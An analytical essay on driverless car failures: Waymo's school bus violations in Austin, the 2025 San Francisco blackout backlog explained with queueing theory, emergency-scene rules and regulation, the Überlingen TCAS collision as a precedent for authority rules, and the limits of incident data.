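The district had wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused, saying its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers were. A halt of more than eight hours a day would have been expensive, but Koopman suggests several narrower measures, such as avoiding scheduled bus stops around their scheduled times. Every district has a list of its stops, and since 2016 Austin's has had an app that tracks its buses. Avoiding the stops would have been a reasonable precaution, since a car that does so doesn't need to recognise the bus.

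### When every car asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from remote assistance that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

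Queueing theory explains why this can happen suddenly. Suppose an agent can answer an average of two requests a minute, and an average of *r* requests arrive each minute at random. In the simplest model, the average time from request to answer is 1/(2 − *r*) minutes.

| Requests per minute | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute |
| 1.5 | 2 minutes |
| 1.9 | 10 minutes |
| 2 or more | Keeps growing |

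Doubling the requests from 1 to 2 a minute therefore far more than doubles the wait. If 3 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 1 a minute. After half an hour, 30 requests are waiting, and a car that asks for help then will wait 15 minutes.

On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are mostly unrelated, so a company can plan its staffing around the average. In a blackout, every car meets the same problem within minutes, and the fleet behaves like the identical traders who all sell at once. The company can't use an average from ordinary days to work out how many agents it needs for a blackout.

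Delays can also create more requests. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that someone may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the company treats each car as a separate case. If the company answers requests in order of arrival, its first 20 answers could go to cars that are still blocked. It would be better to start with the cars that are blocking an ambulance or the most traffic.

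Smith wrote before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he offered two other possibilities, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut might have disrupted the wireless connection between the cars and the staff, or the cars' software might have rejected everything the staff suggested. Waymo's account supports the queueing explanation, but the others could still apply to some cars. The company has not said how many requests it received, how long cars waited or how many stalled.

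Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It says they worked in smaller power cuts and that it is now changing them to suit the fleet's current size. Cars will receive information about local power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In effect, the company has kept the rule about dark signals and moved decisions on doubtful cases from its staff to the software.

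This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a check. The effect on safety at junctions depends on how often staff used to catch mistakes, which Waymo has not published. Human confirmation isn't always safer, as the wrong answer in Austin showed three weeks after the blackout.

Another remedy would be for the car to pull over before waiting for an answer, so that a slow answer would inconvenience only its passengers. Smith says a car that stops in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't deserve to be classified as a vehicle that needs no human to take over. He has campaigned for four years for the industry's definitions to set a minimum standard for where and how such a car may stop.

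### Why emergency scenes are hard to specify

During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where drivers had to follow the officer's signals instead of the usual rules. Driverless cars have repeatedly had trouble with situations like this. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to their developers that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

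The letter includes no incident count or company names, so it can't show whether the problem is growing faster than the fleets. Individual reports can also be hard to interpret. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) calls the criticism "a little overblown", because the car moved after a few moments and another ambulance had stopped just up the road. The account is opinionated and based on a video, and an investigator would need the dispatch times to tell whether the delay mattered.

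NHTSA says that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases", and crews do attend crashes and fires every day. But each scene is laid out differently, so a car may have encountered thousands of emergency vehicles but never a particular arrangement of hoses, flares and parked fire engines.

Gestures are especially hard to turn into rules. A raised palm means "stop", but the car also has to work out whom it is meant for, which may depend on where the officer is looking. The same officer may wave one lane through and hold the next. A human driver who is unsure can catch the officer's eye, creep forward and see whether the officer objects. Feltovich and colleagues consider this exchange of signals and acknowledgements essential to teamwork, but a driverless car can take little part in it. The officer also can't tell whether the car has understood.

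Flares have no fixed meaning either. A line of them may close a lane, mark a hazard or guide traffic around one. An officer who has just arrived may have laid only two of the ten flares needed, and drivers infer the rest of the line. A rule such as "never cross a line of flares" would need to define a line, and it would trap a car that was already on the wrong side when the officer laid the flares.

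The hardest question may be who has authority. After a crash, the first person to direct traffic is often a passer-by. A driverless car that obeys only people in police uniform will ignore a firefighter, a road worker or a helpful driver standing in front of a wreck. But if it obeys anyone who waves, a prankster or a thief can stop it, and the experiments by Karpus and colleagues suggest that some people would take advantage of this. Human drivers judge whether a person's claim to authority makes sense in the circumstances. Adding "unless a person with authority directs otherwise" to the car's rules is easy, but the system that detects this exception must still make that judgement.

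### Rules that replace gestures with messages

Regulators have mostly avoided this problem by giving emergency crews other ways to reach the company. California's new regulations require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave the area and stay out, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company that fails to comply risks the same permit penalties it would face for traffic violations.

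Other rules are on their way:

| Rule or proposal | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **California regulations** | Answer calls in 30 seconds; clear a closed area on two minutes' notice; keep an up-to-date plan telling crews how to deal with the cars | Adopted |
| **California Senate Bill 1246** | Fines of up to $10,000 for obstructing emergency crews for more than 30 minutes; more support from operators | Applies from 2028 |
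| **Texas regulations** | A licence and an emergency response plan | Announced by June 2026 |
| **AV Emergency Response Coordination Act** (federal) | A hotline that answers in 30 seconds; closed areas for up to 72 hours; minimum performance standards within two years | Bill before Congress |

The details of the California bill come from IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), those of the Texas rules from EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), and those of the federal bill from Fischer's *Green Lights and Red Flags* (2026).

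An electronic message is much easier for a car to follow than a hand signal, because its meaning doesn't depend on who is looking at whom. Such messages suit a large fire that will close several streets for hours. They can't help the first ambulance to arrive, because somebody has to send the message before the two minutes begin, and a car at 40 km/h can travel 1.3 kilometres in that time. Cars therefore still have to interpret the scene themselves for the first few minutes of an emergency. The fines would not have applied in the Austin ambulance case, since the car moved long before 30 minutes had passed.

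These arrangements also require emergency crews to adapt to the cars. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles, and researchers at Texas A&M have written a guide to help crews in Texas recognise and handle automated vehicles. *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Trefz, Ivie and colleagues, 2025) reports gaps in both knowledge and policy. Even a 30-second call to a car company takes a firefighter away from the fire, and Smith argues that crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the technology.

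The alternative is to require the cars to understand the scene. NHTSA is working on national performance standards in a three-year, $5 million partnership with a standards body linked to SAE, the engineering society that defines levels of vehicle automation. It is also drafting new guidance on emergency crews and remote assistance. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* notes that federal law requires such standards to be strictly objective. A test therefore has to specify the gesture, the flares and the correct response, which is hard. Developers could then train their cars to pass that particular test. Varying the layout at random would make this harder, as training in many different kitchens did for the cooking agents, but regulators would still have to define the correct response to each layout.

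### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Aviation has a worldwide answer to a similar question about authority. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. The two aircraft still collided, killing all 71 people on board.

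TCAS sends a radio query about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply includes the aircraft's altitude, and the system calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. It uses changes in that distance to estimate when the other aircraft will be closest. If the two are 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots, they will meet in 50 seconds. At cruising height, the system warns the crew of traffic a little under 50 seconds before the estimated closest point, and tells them to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it.

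This is a coordination problem of the kind Lewis described. The aircraft are safe if one climbs and the other descends, but they may collide if both do the same. When one aircraft's TCAS selects a descent, it sends a radio message to the other's TCAS, which must then select a climb. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its selection, with the address serving as an arbitrary tie-breaker.

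Over Überlingen, the two systems coordinated correctly, but the air traffic controller didn't know what they had chosen.

| Local time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| **11:34:42** | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| **11:34:49** | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| **11:34:56** | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend; the Boeing's crew complies, while the Tupolev continues to descend |
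| **11:35:03** | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| **11:35:32** | The aircraft collide |

Each crew followed an instruction from a source it had reason to trust. Germany's air accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. When the controller and TCAS gave the Tupolev crew conflicting instructions, the crew had no clear rule about which to follow.

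Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines planes had nearly collided in much the same way, when one crew followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS had told them to climb. The violent manoeuvre that avoided a collision injured about 100 people. The near miss had exposed the same gap in the rules, but no clear worldwide rule followed in time.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, clarified in 2003 that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller says otherwise. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Without this restriction on controllers, pilots in an emergency could still receive orders that they must ignore.

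TCAS gets priority over the controller because its information is more recent than the controller's radar and its instructions to the two crews always match. A controller may choose just as good a manoeuvre for one aircraft, but if only one crew follows the controller, the two aircraft's manoeuvres are no longer coordinated. The priority rule fits the argument from incomplete contracts that control should go to whoever can best decide in the situation. The controller, who sees all the traffic, is best placed to decide in the minutes before a conflict, but TCAS is better placed in the last 35 seconds.

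With the priority rule, a crew might still descend when told to climb. A later version of TCAS is better at detecting when one aircraft isn't complying, and can reverse the other aircraft's instruction so that the two separate. A good coordination rule needs a similar provision for a partner who breaks it.

The controller's workload also contributed to the accident. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, a night-time practice his employer had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled part of his own collision warning system and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not phone to warn him. The arrangement worked on quiet nights but, like Waymo's confirmation requests in the blackout, it depended on a person who was too busy when needed.

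This solution would be hard to copy on the road, because TCAS coordinates a small number of aircraft that carry compatible equipment, and their trained pilots only have to climb or descend. Pedestrians and police officers can't coordinate with a car by transponder or data link. But precedence rules don't require that equipment. Waymo could have programmed its cars from the start to put stopping for a school bus ahead of making way for it, and the company could still decide when a remote agent's answer may override a car's decision to stop.

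### What one incident can prove

Investigators can learn more from a single incident about a fleet of driverless cars than about human drivers. One person passing a school bus reveals little about other people. When Waymo found the conflict between its two instructions, it could conclude that all 3,067 cars with that software had the same defect, and it could correct them all in under two weeks. Once investigators establish how a failure happened, they therefore know that it can happen again wherever the software and the circumstances are the same.

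Investigations are poor evidence of how often the cars fail to wait for school buses. Investigators open a case because something went wrong, so they don't investigate cars that wait properly. The violations in Austin were discovered because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. A city with fewer cameras would record fewer violations even if the cars behaved identically. NHTSA's filing for its new inquiry marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

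Remote assistance is even harder to measure. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about it in February 2026 and reports that they refused to disclose how often their staff intervene (Markey, 2026). Without that number, one wrong answer could be one in a hundred or one in a million. The companies also differed in where their staff work, what qualifications they require and how much connection delay they allow, any of which might affect how often staff make mistakes.

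Comparisons with human drivers depend heavily on the missing figures. Koopman divides Waymo's 24 violations by its roughly 200 cars in Austin to get 12%, and estimates that about 1% of the area's human drivers are caught passing a stopped bus. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day. If it meets 12 times as many stopped buses as a private car does, the two rates per stopped bus are the same.

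He also suggests that people learn faster than Waymo's software, citing the school district's police, who say that about 98% of drivers with one ticket in the first semester did not get a second. Chance alone could produce that figure. If 1% of drivers get a ticket at random in one period, about 99% of those drivers will get no ticket in the next, equally long period, even if they learned nothing. The fall in violations by all drivers is better evidence that people respond. Violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the cameras to a little over 7,000.

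Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers around school buses has the same weakness. The company says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week across the United States. But a fair comparison needs the number of encounters in Austin and the share in which human drivers there fail to stop. Footage from the cameras on the district's buses could provide both, if someone counted the vehicles that stopped as well as those that didn't.
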